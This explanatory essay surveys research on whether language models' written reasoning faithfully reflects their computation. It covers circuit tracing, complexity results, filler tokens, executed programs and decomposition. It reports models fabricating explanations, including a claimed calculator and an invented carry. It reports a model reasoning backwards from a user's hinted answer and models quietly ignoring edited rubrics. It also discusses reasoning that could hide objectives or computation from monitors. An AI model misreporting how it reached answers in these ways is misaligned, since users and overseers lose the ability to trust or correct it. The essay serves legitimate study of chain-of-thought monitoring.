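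These two claims are in tension. If a backup takes over when the line is removed, the model didn't need the line but may still have been using it. Suppose a bank refuses any applicant who fails either a debt check or an income check, and someone fails both. Removing the debt check would not change the decision, yet "refused because of debts" would be true but incomplete. Redundancy therefore makes removal tests harder to interpret. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* found that how often answers survive such edits varies widely between tasks.

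Redundancy is still a problem for anyone who wants to act on an explanation. If the applicant reads "refused because of debts", pays off the debts and applies again, the bank will refuse again.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, a tool from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. An attribution graph shows how *features* (patterns of activity that often stand for a recognisable concept, such as "ends in 9") influence one another and the next token on a single prompt. Researchers draw the graph from a more interpretable replacement model and prune the weaker connections. The graph therefore omits anything the replacement model fails to capture, and it doesn't show why the original network attended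 to particular tokens.

The graph describes a stand-in for the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. They test it by suppressing or swapping features in the real model and observing the effect on the output.

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One approximated the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other determined only the last digit, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Combining the approximate sum with the last digit gives 95.

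The last-digit features work like a memorised addition table, and the model also uses them outside arithmetic exercises. In one citation, it had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal came out, which meant adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that these features affect the output.

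Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked how it had got that, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this conversation showed the same features as before. The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but it seems to have made up the carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add through a different process.

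This counts against the idea that an explanation is faithful if it comes from the same weights as the answer, because the same model produced both within one short conversation. Barez and colleagues list the case among the failures of chain of thought, but the model had already answered when it wrote the explanation, so the case is much more direct evidence about post-hoc explanation. If the model had written out the carrying before answering, those digits would have been part of its input, and it might have used them.

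### A chain of thought built backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also studied reasoning that came before the answer. In one problem the model needed √0.64, and the graph indicated that it did compute the square root of 64. In another it needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model was apparently guessing.

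In a third problem, the model needed the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model was about to multiply the cosine by 5. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5.

Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to reach the new one. In the √0.64 problem, by contrast, the model always reached the correct answer, whatever the user suggested.

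The cosine case is strong evidence that a chain of thought can misdescribe its own origins. The model derived 0.8 from 4 but presented it as a step towards 4. This doesn't show that the final answer was independent of the written step, since the model may well have multiplied the written 0.8 by 5 to get 4. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues wrote that the intermediate steps had little causal impact on the answer. In the 2026 version, they wrote instead that the model worked backwards from the hint, which is closer to what Lindsey and colleagues showed.

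These are individual cases, and the researchers chose them because the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had a clear guess about what they would find in the cosine problems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that this kind of tracing can distinguish faithful computation from rationalisation, but is laborious and handles only one example at a time. Tracing can't yet show how common backwards reasoning is. The evidence for parallel computation is broader, since Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways at work on almost every prompt they investigated.

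### When a simplification is good enough

A language model computes in parallel, so its written reasoning is bound to leave things out, as every explanation does. The causal-abstraction standard that Barez and colleagues use allows omissions as long as the text gets the important causes right.

Another graph from Lindsey and colleagues suggests what a good simplification could look like. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but it also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The sentence "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would leave out the direct link but correctly identify a step that mattered.

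Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests that look for unmentioned hints confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They say some loss is unavoidable when a distributed computation is turned into a linear narrative. Barez and colleagues grant that such tests can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. That danger is a good reason to check a medical system before trusting its explanations, but it doesn't settle whether a particular omission makes an explanation unfaithful.

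They do better when they separate failures by how much a reader can still learn from the text. They call it actively misleading when a model rationalises an answer that came from a bias in the prompt. They consider the reasoning partially useful when a model silently corrects itself, for instance by writing that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16 and later using the right value, 13. And where a model took an unmentioned shortcut, they describe the chain of thought as "lossy, not false". (They put 36 + 59 in this last group, which seems generous given the carried 1.)

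This concession considerably narrows the argument from distributed computation. The architecture gives us reason to expect incomplete explanations, but researchers need evidence about the particular case, as in the cosine problem, to show that an explanation omits something critical or invents something.

### Are people any better?

People don't describe their neurons when they give reasons, and Sarkar notes that their explanations usually work well enough. But Barez and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 work, which found that people often give plausible but inaccurate accounts of why they did something. They also cite studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, in which the hemisphere that dominates language produced made-up reasons for actions the other hemisphere had started. If we accept reconstructed reasons from people, it may seem unfair to demand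 more from a model.

Barez and colleagues answer by pointing to three differences between people and models. In critical fields, people's accounts can be checked against documents and other evidence, while researchers often use chains of thought without checking them this way. Training can also teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to write reasoning that hides its objectives, and people do not normally learn to speak this way. Finally, it would be wrong to inspect people's brains whenever we doubted them, but we may inspect a model's activations.

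The answer about training seems the most important because it means experience with human explanations may be a poor guide to how models' explanations fail. The first answer is an argument for checking models' explanations, since an auditor could compare a model's stated reasons with documents too. The third shows that we are allowed to look inside a model, but Barez and colleagues themselves say the most detailed methods for doing so scale poorly.

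### How much research relies on the assumption

The estimate that 21.7% of papers rely on faithful reasoning comes from 1,000 preprints dated between April 2024 and June 2025. Each mentioned chain of thought in its abstract and was at least eight pages long. A program extracted up to 12,000 characters from each paper, including the abstract, the conclusion and any passages about interpretability or transparency. GPT-4o then sorted the papers into five levels:

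- The paper makes no claim that chain of thought makes a model interpretable.
- It mentions interpretability only in passing.
- It shows the reasoning to people as an explanation, but nothing else depends on it (15.2%).
- Its method depends on the reasoning reflecting the computation (18.6%).
- A safety or deployment argument depends on it (3.1%).

The last two make up the 21.7%. GPT-4o had to identify them by checking which of a paper's claims would be false if chains of thought did not reflect a model's computation.

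A human annotator then classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two agreed to within one level on 80% of them, which is a lenient measure on a five-level scale. GPT-4o put 10 papers in the top two levels that the annotator placed lower. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o would have put about 22 papers in those levels, and the annotator would have rejected nearly half of them. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought in their methods, for example as a training signal, without claiming that the chains explained anything. GPT-4o's instructions encouraged it to count such papers, since they gave "rewarding or verifying individual reasoning steps" as an example of relying on faithfulness. The true share could be well below 21.7%, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged in the top levels.

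Barez and colleagues added further automated and manual checks for the high-stakes fields, where the shares were mostly higher. These groups are small, and the figures changed between versions of the paper:

| Papers relying on chain of thought for interpretability | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 244 of 1,000 (24%) | 217 of 1,000 (22%) |
| Medicine | 16 of 42 (38%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |
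| Autonomous systems or robots | 17 of 27 (63%) | 14 of 37 (38%) |
| Law (with finance in 2026) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |

The later version used a stricter definition, so the columns are not quite comparable. The medical share held steady, but it is based on only 35 papers. The count supports a modest version of the worry, that a fair number of researchers build on an assumption they could have tested.

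### Useful without being sufficient

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches the correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the justification and learn from it. But the doctor may also come to trust the model's medical reasoning and not notice when the copying produces a wrong diagnosis. Sarkar suggests that chatbots offer arguments for and against an answer, with a warning that these do not explain how the model produced it.

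Monitoring also requires less than a full explanation. If a model is planning something harmful, a monitor only needs some sign of it to appear in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests that such signs may appear, because prompting a model to think out loud puts more of the relevant computation into natural language. Barez and colleagues accept that a model may need the written steps to compute its answer on complex tasks, and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

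## The view that written reasoning is part of the computation on hard tasks

A model may need its written steps because it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. The network has a fixed number of layers, and the computation for a token passes through each layer once. A layer can read what the layer below it produced for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers produced. So the network can send a result from its top layers back to the bottom for further work only by writing it as a token, which enters the bottom layer at the next step.

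Suppose a model is asked for the final order of five cups in a row, labelled A to E, after fifty swaps. If the first swap exchanges positions 1 and 3, ABCDE becomes CBADE. If the second exchanges positions 3 and 5, the row becomes CBEDA. The order of the swaps matters, since the same two in reverse give EBADC. If the model writes the new arrangement after every swap, each step is easy because it requires only the last arrangement and the next swap. A model that has to answer at once must combine all fifty swaps inside its layers.

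The model could combine the swaps in pairs rather than one at a time. It would work out the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on in parallel, then pair up the results in the same way until one remained. Fifty swaps would take six rounds (50 → 25 → 13 → 7 → 4 → 2 → 1), which a network with dozens of layers could manage in principle. But the number of layers is fixed and the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, so this method fails once the sequence is long enough.

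### What the theorems establish

A transformer that answers at once probably has no shortcut for combining rearrangements of five items. Researchers compare such a transformer with TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Combining rearrangements of five items is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, and a standard conjecture holds that TC⁰ does not cover all of NC¹.

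*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that, if this conjecture is true, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve the rearrangement problem at every length when it answers immediately, but it can when it first writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the sequence. More generally, the paper showed that T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates, because the model can write the output of one gate per token and look up earlier outputs as it needs them.

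Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the benefit depends on the amount of writing. Let n be the length of the input and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens. Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left side means that the transformer can do anything a Turing machine (a standard idealised computer) can do in about t(n) steps. The right side means that it can do nothing that requires more than about t(n) + log n units of memory. Under the usual conjectures, this gives:

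| Intermediate tokens | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still not whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another |
| About n | Any task that means updating one of a fixed set of states as each item arrives, such as the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

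The proofs that writing out reasoning helps rely on idealisations. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. Both papers also show what a model could do with some setting of its weights, but training may not find that setting.

Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on the five-item problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing. Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, so the researchers trained other models to predict the intermediate arrangements without receiving them as input. Only the models that could read their own steps solved the problem well.

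### Erasing the reasoning of trained models

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to trained models. It defines a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth computation can reach on it. If an experimenter replaces a model's reasoning with text that does not depend on that reasoning, the model cannot score above the ceiling, regardless of its training.

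They tested this on the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. Small transformers that wrote down every intermediate result got every answer right, for sequences of up to 128 rearrangements. When filler replaced the written results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained to answer without writing could handle sequences of about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. These models handled well over one rearrangement per layer, so they had learned shortcuts, but each still had a limit.

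The results for large models are harder to interpret. He and colleagues described the same task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. It got 62% right on sequences of four rotations and 29% on sequences of eight, but at most 3% without written reasoning. A model that size should have enough depth to handle four rotations, and the Qwen3 models did just as badly on related problems where 100% accuracy is possible. So the models needed to write even where the theory doesn't require it, presumably because they had never learned to do the task without writing.

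On competition mathematics, erasing the reasoning lowered the models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. They evidently could not solve most of these problems immediately, so they worked out the answers while writing. But the erased text usually also contained the answer. When Qwen3-32B was given only the first half of its reasoning on one set of problems, it answered 33% correctly, and that half already contained the right answer for 38%. Shuffling the sentences barely affected accuracy. At the last step, the model may therefore just find the sentence that states the answer, and these tests do not show which earlier sentences helped the model reach that answer.

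### Needed and decorative reasoning

On this view, faithfulness varies by task. A model can reach some answers only by writing out the reasoning, but the reasoning is decorative when the model would have given the same answer without it. Research on monitoring AI systems uses the same distinction, because steps that a model needs to reach its answer are harder to disguise.

With the cups, if the model writes a wrong arrangement after swap 20, it will probably get the wrong answer after swap 50. If it writes something wrong on the way to naming the capital of France, it can still say "Paris". What counts as hard also depends on the model, so a small model may need the same sentences that a larger one writes as decoration. (Experiments that insert errors at different levels of difficulty, or probe a model's activations during arithmetic, bear on how often each happens.)

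Written reasoning can be true even if the model didn't need to write it to reach the answer. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that, on an easy question, the model may work something out beforehand and then report it in both the reasoning and the answer.

The same post defends models that ignore mistakes in their reasoning. It imagines an experimenter who asks someone which language most people in Paris speak, then takes control of their voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian. When the experimenter gives back control just before the answer, the person can say "Italian", which is false but consistent with what they were made to say, or "French", which is true but contradicts it. An honest person would probably say "French", but a test that plants errors in a chain of thought would count this as unfaithful.

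Barez and colleagues count silent error correction as a failure of faithfulness, because a reader who followed the written steps would not reach the model's answer. Both positions seem right, since saying "French" is good behaviour but the sentence about Italian still doesn't explain it. Nostalgebraist's defence works best for errors that an experimenter has planted, but models also silently correct errors they made themselves, as in the hypotenuse example.

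More ambitiously, nostalgebraist argues that when a model needs written reasoning, whatever one serial step passes to the next has to go through the written tokens, which are in a language people can read. This is a good reason to read them. The reasoning would be faithful if the model used the words in their ordinary sense, but the theorems do not guarantee that. He and colleagues state that none of their results require a chain to be faithful or readable.

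### Computing over dots

One way to test whether the words matter is to replace them with meaningless text. In 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* found no benefit from replacing the reasoning with dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers could learn to benefit from the dots. In one of its tasks, the model sees a list of digit pairs and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in each position, counting only the last digit of each sum. Given 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the digits of the last three pairs add up to 10 in both positions.

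A small transformer was trained to tell whether any three inputs in a list add up to zero. It failed on long lists when it answered at once, but reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots before the answer. In the method that Pfau and colleagues describe, the network uses each dot to add two of the inputs, and a later layer checks for a third input that brings the total to zero. To learn this, the network needed training examples that spelled out the pairwise sums, and examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not work.

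Some large models now benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 problems such as "If x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, what is 3y − 79?" Its accuracy rose from 31% to 61% when they put filler between the question and the answer, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%. Copying the activations at the filler positions from one problem into another changed the answer about 35% of the time, so the models were using those positions. The changed answer was usually wrong for the original problem and did not match the other problem's answer either.

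An improvement from writing more text therefore does not by itself show that the words matter. But dots help in a different way from written steps. The model does not choose them, so it cannot use them to pass a result back to the bottom layer. They allow more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, and Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with polynomially many dots is still limited to TC⁰. Brauer and colleagues found that, with dots, the intermediate values (102, then 81, then 243 in the example above) formed in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote its reasoning out, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it.

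So dots cannot replace the written arrangements when the list of swaps is long. Filler is a more serious problem for readers of shorter reasoning, because a model could use sensible-looking sentences as filler while computing something else. That computation may still be detectable. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases by examining activations at the filler tokens, although they chose tasks with clear intermediate values to find.

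### Training on the wrong reasoning

A different test keeps the form of the reasoning and breaks its connection to the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before each path, the training data showed a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells it considered and their estimated distances. In a second dataset, each maze came with the trace from a different maze but still had its own correct path. The table shows the percentage of test mazes each model solved:

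| Test mazes | Trained on paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Kruskal's algorithm | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Depth-first search | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Caves with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they did about as well as those trained on correct traces, or better. The gap was larger on a second type of training maze, where models trained on swapped traces solved 89.1% and those trained on correct traces solved 56.2%.

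This is strong evidence that training on reasoning can improve a model's answers even when the reasoning has nothing to do with the problem, but weaker evidence about reasoning that does fit the problem. Swapped training teaches a model to write traces that carry no information about the current maze, so the traces can serve only as filler. These mazes therefore didn't require the model to store intermediate results in its text. Tracking the cups does require this, and a model couldn't do it using a trace from a different game.

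The models trained on correct traces are more worrying, because their reasoning looked relevant. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of their correct paths came with a valid trace. In a separate experiment with less training data, that share was 51.8% on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. In one case, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths raised the share of mazes solved from 56% to 89% but lowered the share of correct paths with a valid trace from 81% to 43%. A single illegal step makes a whole trace invalid, though, so some of the invalid traces may have been mostly right.

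Valmeekam and colleagues also tried swapping only some of the traces. Swapping a few lowered accuracy, but swapping more brought it back up. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. Alternatively, a model trained on a mixture may learn to rely on its traces and then do worse when they are wrong.

### Reasoning as stored state

*State over Tokens* describes how a model can need the text it writes to reach an answer, even if that text doesn't explain how it got there. It compares the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can read a whiteboard and add one word to it before each reset. The person would write whatever helps them continue. They might leave out most of their thinking, or use abbreviations that an observer would misread.

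The paper's example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. To calculate 42, it first writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. It needs these numbers, but they do not show the formula that produced them. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would still work, but anyone who took the written numbers to be the Catalan numbers would be wrong.

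*State over Tokens* concludes too broadly that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation of the computation. If a model writes CBADE and then CBEDA, a reader learns an intermediate result on which the answer depends, though not how the model carried out the swap. That is enough to meet the causal-abstraction standard. The "add 10" program shows that a private code is possible, but not that models use one. The paper itself gives a reason to doubt that they would, since training on ordinary language may push models to store their results in ordinary language too, but it leaves the question open.

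### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Even if the words have their usual meaning, it may be hard to see which of them did the work. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in mathematical reasoning by small Qwen3 models. They stopped the model before and after a step, had it finish the solution 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. With s for the text so far and a for the step, the importance of the step is

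A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer from s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding the step. In one solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and its chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. The two remarks look much alike on the page.

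Only about 2% of steps shifted the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues trained language models to pick out these steps from the text and scored them on a scale where random ranking gets about 0.02. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect model would have scored only about 0.5 to 0.6. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with right ones. Models without this training did much worse. The study did not test human readers.

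These results count against treating readable reasoning as self-explanatory, but they do not show that the other 98% of steps were unnecessary. Suppose a model tracking the cups writes the correct arrangement every time. Stopping it before any step makes no difference because it will write the same arrangement again, so every step scores zero. Yet the model needs those arrangements to reach the answer. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary and still have zero importance on their measure.

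The same problem affects Du and colleagues' finding about where better performance comes from. When Qwen3-1.7B used its longer "thinking" mode, the share of solutions that were likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved more problems before the response began. But they estimated those chances by letting the model write out the rest of its reasoning, so a high chance at the start may mean only that the model can reliably solve the problem in writing.

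## Does a fixed structure tie the answer to the reasoning?

It is hard to tell from free text which sentences a model used. A developer can instead have the model reason in a fixed structure, where each part has a stated job. Whether the answer then depends on the reasoning comes down to what produces the answer. For the loan applicant who earns £2,400 a month and pays £1,100 on debts, a bank could use three kinds of structure:

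- *A form.* The model fills in set fields, such as "debts affordable: no", and then writes its decision. It can read the form, but it can still read the application too.
- *Separate sub-questions.* The model splits the decision into smaller questions and answers each one in a fresh context, without seeing the rest of the application. It then decides using the collected answers.
- *An executed program.* The model writes its reasoning as code or a formula, and ordinary software runs it. The software produces the decision.

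### Programs that compute the answer

The answer is tied most firmly to the reasoning when the reasoning includes a program that is run to produce the answer. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) built a two-stage system of this kind in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In the translation stage, a language model turns the question into a chain that mixes English comments with code. In the problem-solving stage, a deterministic solver runs the code and returns the answer.

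One of their questions says that Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time to shingle a house, and that Rob takes 2 hours. How many minutes does Royce take? The model broke this into sub-questions, noted which ones depended on others, and quoted the words that supported each. Under each sub-question it wrote a line of code:

```
minutes_rob = 2 * 60
minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40
answer = minutes_royce
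```

A Python interpreter ran the code and returned the correct answer, 280. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model mixed up hours and minutes and answered 120. For other tasks, the researchers used a planner to work out a kitchen robot's actions and a small rule engine to work out family relationships (for example, a daughter's son is a grandson).

With OpenAI's Codex as the translator, the method beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. It scored 72.3% against 63.3% on grade-school mathematics, and 58.9% against 48.5% on family relationships. It did worse on the tenth, a set of questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", scoring 63.0% against 72.5%. Those questions mostly require recalling facts, and Codex often made syntax errors in the logic language.

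When Lyu and colleagues removed the solver and had the model write the same kind of chain but state the answer itself, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 50.8 percentage points. With the solver, the answer has to follow from the code, so changing 40 to 50 in the second line changes the answer to 290.

This guarantee covers only the code. The solver ignores the English comments, which may not match the code beneath them, so a user who reads only the comments has no guarantee. Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that the translation stage remains opaque. The program shows how the solver reached the answer, but not why the model wrote that code.

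For arithmetic this may not matter much, because the question largely fixes the program. Judgements leave the model more room. Suppose the loan model writes a single line:

```
refuse = (1100 / 2400) > 0.40
```

The ratio is about 46%, so the program refuses the loan, and the line correctly shows how it reached that result. But if the model would have written 0.50 for an applicant from a different postcode, then the postcode influenced the decision and the program doesn't show it. In the extreme case, the model could write a program that just outputs "Refuse". The decision would depend entirely on that program, but reading it would not reveal why the loan was refused. Kumar and Talukdar objected that the explanation in older pipelines may only pass on a choice the first network has already made, and the same objection applies here.

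*Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, claims faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition seems unnecessary, because even if the model mistranslates a puzzle, the code still accurately records how the solver reached the wrong answer.

A correct answer can also come from a flawed chain. Lyu and colleagues had people check chains that led to correct answers, and they rated over 90% fully correct in mathematics but only 66.7% on the fact-based questions. One chain contained the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India, yet it led to the right answer to a question about Karachi and Alexander the Great.

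Later systems concentrate on getting the code to run. *SymbolLKG* (2026) feeds error messages back to the model, which rewrites its code until the code runs or time runs out. This deals with syntax errors, but a program that runs can still misrepresent the question. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) allows for translation errors by falling back on a looser form of logic when the strict one fails.

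### Software that checks or corrects the reasoning

Software can also test a model's reasoning by carrying out the steps without being given the answer. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) defines an executable explanation as a list of steps that specifies the operations to perform but leaves out the intermediate results and the final answer. An independent executor, consisting of GPT-4o-mini and some calculation and rule-matching tools, receives the steps without the question. Yang calls the explanation trustworthy if the executor still reaches the correct answer.

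The executor reproduced 98.1% of the model's correct answers on grade-school mathematics, 95.4% on competition mathematics and 94.9% on predicting the output of code. It reproduced only 38.5% on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, because the steps didn't contain those facts.

A high score shows that the steps are enough to reach the answer, not that the model used them. The steps may also reveal the answer, because Yang generated them with ordinary prompting methods such as chain of thought, which normally produce steps that state their results.

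In *REFLEX*, a system that Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) describe in *Language Models with Rationality*, the software can overrule the model. For each possible answer to a question, the system asks a language model why that answer might be true, then why those reasons might be true, and so on. It also asks the model whether it accepts each statement and each inference, and how confident it is. The result is a graph with more than 350 statements and rules per question on average. A solver then looks for the cheapest way to make the graph consistent:

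total cost = Σ c_s (over the statements s whose truth value it flips) + Σ c_r (over the rules r that it leaves broken)

Here c_s is the model's confidence in its verdict on a statement, and c_r is the weight of a rule.

In one case, the model labeled as true that heating ice melts it and that melting results in a puddle, but labeled "Heating ice will leave a puddle" false. Changing that last label to true was the repair with the lowest penalty, so the solver made the change and the system answered correctly. Across three datasets, the share of applicable rules that the system followed rose from 85.7–88.2% to 95.9–96.6%, while accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

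Kassner and colleagues call the resulting graph a faithful explanation of the overall system, but say they make no claim about the language model's internal reasoning. This distinction matters for the ice question, where the graph correctly explains why the system accepted the statement that heated ice leaves a puddle, even though the language model inside the system had rejected it.

### Answering sub-questions separately

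Many questions don't translate well into code. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) kept everything in English and changed which text the model was given. For the question "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?", the model generated subquestions about when each band was formed, got the answers 1996 and 2004, and answered yes.

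The model broke questions into sub-questions in two ways. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it wrote all the sub-questions and answers in one text, with the original question in view. In *factored decomposition*, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, then received the original question with the collected answers. The comparison is useful because both methods use the same question-and-answer format, but only the factored one hides the original question while the model answers the sub-questions.

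The researchers tested a relative of Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions:

| | Ordinary chain of thought | Decomposition in one text | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after someone inserted a mistake in the reasoning (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means the model needed more of it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
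| Drop in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The format alone made the model about three times as likely to change its answer after an inserted mistake. But it hardly changed how much of the reasoning the model needed, and it made the model *more* likely to go along with a user's wrong suggestion. The reasoning never mentioned that suggestion. Separating the contexts reduced the effect of the suggestion by more than half compared with ordinary chain of thought. (A second source of bias, examples in which the correct option was always "A", had little effect on any of the three methods.)

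Factored decomposition helped here because the model could not see the user's suggestion while answering the sub-questions, so there was less hidden influence for the reasoning to omit. This doesn't mean the model became better at reporting its influences. In the final step it could see the original question again, including the suggestion, and accuracy still fell by 9.2 points.

Factored decomposition also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Sometimes the model wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own, or collected answers that supported more than one option and then chose one without explaining why. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, which is now very old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

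### Editing a form

After a model fills in a form, it still produces the answer itself and can still see the original input. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer depends on the form. They chose tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the form, so there is one correct answer after each edit to the form.

Suppose a model grades a student's work by filling in a rubric with 1, 0, 1 and then writing a grade, which should be the number of 1s. It writes 2, which matches the rubric. An experimenter then changes the rubric to 1, 1, 1, leaves the student's work alone, and has the model write the grade again. If it writes 3, it followed the rubric, but if it writes 2, it got the grade some other way, perhaps by judging the work directly. It can't be copying its first grade, because that grade is no longer in the text.

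Somov and colleagues did this with twelve open models, from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, with the Qwen3 models' built-in reasoning mode switched off. These are the averages across the twelve, in %:

| Task | Form | Answer matched the model's own form | Answer matched the edited form | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True-or-false rubric | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| Checking claims | Yes-or-no answers to sub-questions | 70 | 55 | 46 |
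| Checking statements against a table | Query over the table | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| Predicting what Python code returns | Line-by-line trace of the variables | 46 | 30 | 23 |

When a model's answer had matched its own form, the answer also followed an edit to that form nearly three-quarters of the time for rubrics and table queries, about two-thirds of the time for claims, and only half the time for code traces. So models use their forms, but not reliably. On the table task, their answers matched the edited queries more often than the models' own queries. One likely reason is that every edited query was made by changing a correct one, while the models' own queries were often faulty.

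The code task gives the clearest sign that a model can reach its answer without using the written trace. One function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace gives y = 4 and the function returns 8. If the experimenter changes the trace to y = 7, a model that follows it should write 14. A model that is good at Python can ignore the trace and work out 8 from the code. The larger Qwen3 models seem to have done this. The 235-billion-parameter version's answers matched its own trace 74% of the time but the edited trace only 17%. On the rubrics, where the grade is hard to guess without adding up the items, larger models followed edits better than most small ones.

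Writing 8 is defensible, because the function does return 8 and the edited trace is false. Nostalgebraist's defence of models that ignore planted errors applies here too. But people use forms partly for control. A teacher who corrects one line of a rubric expects the grade to change, and loses that control if the model regrades the work without saying so.

Somov and colleagues edited the forms in two ways. A *counterfactual* edit introduced an error into a form the model had filled in correctly, and a *correction* replaced a form containing mistakes with the right one. Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. Somov and colleagues conclude that changing the form disrupts an answer more easily than it repairs one.

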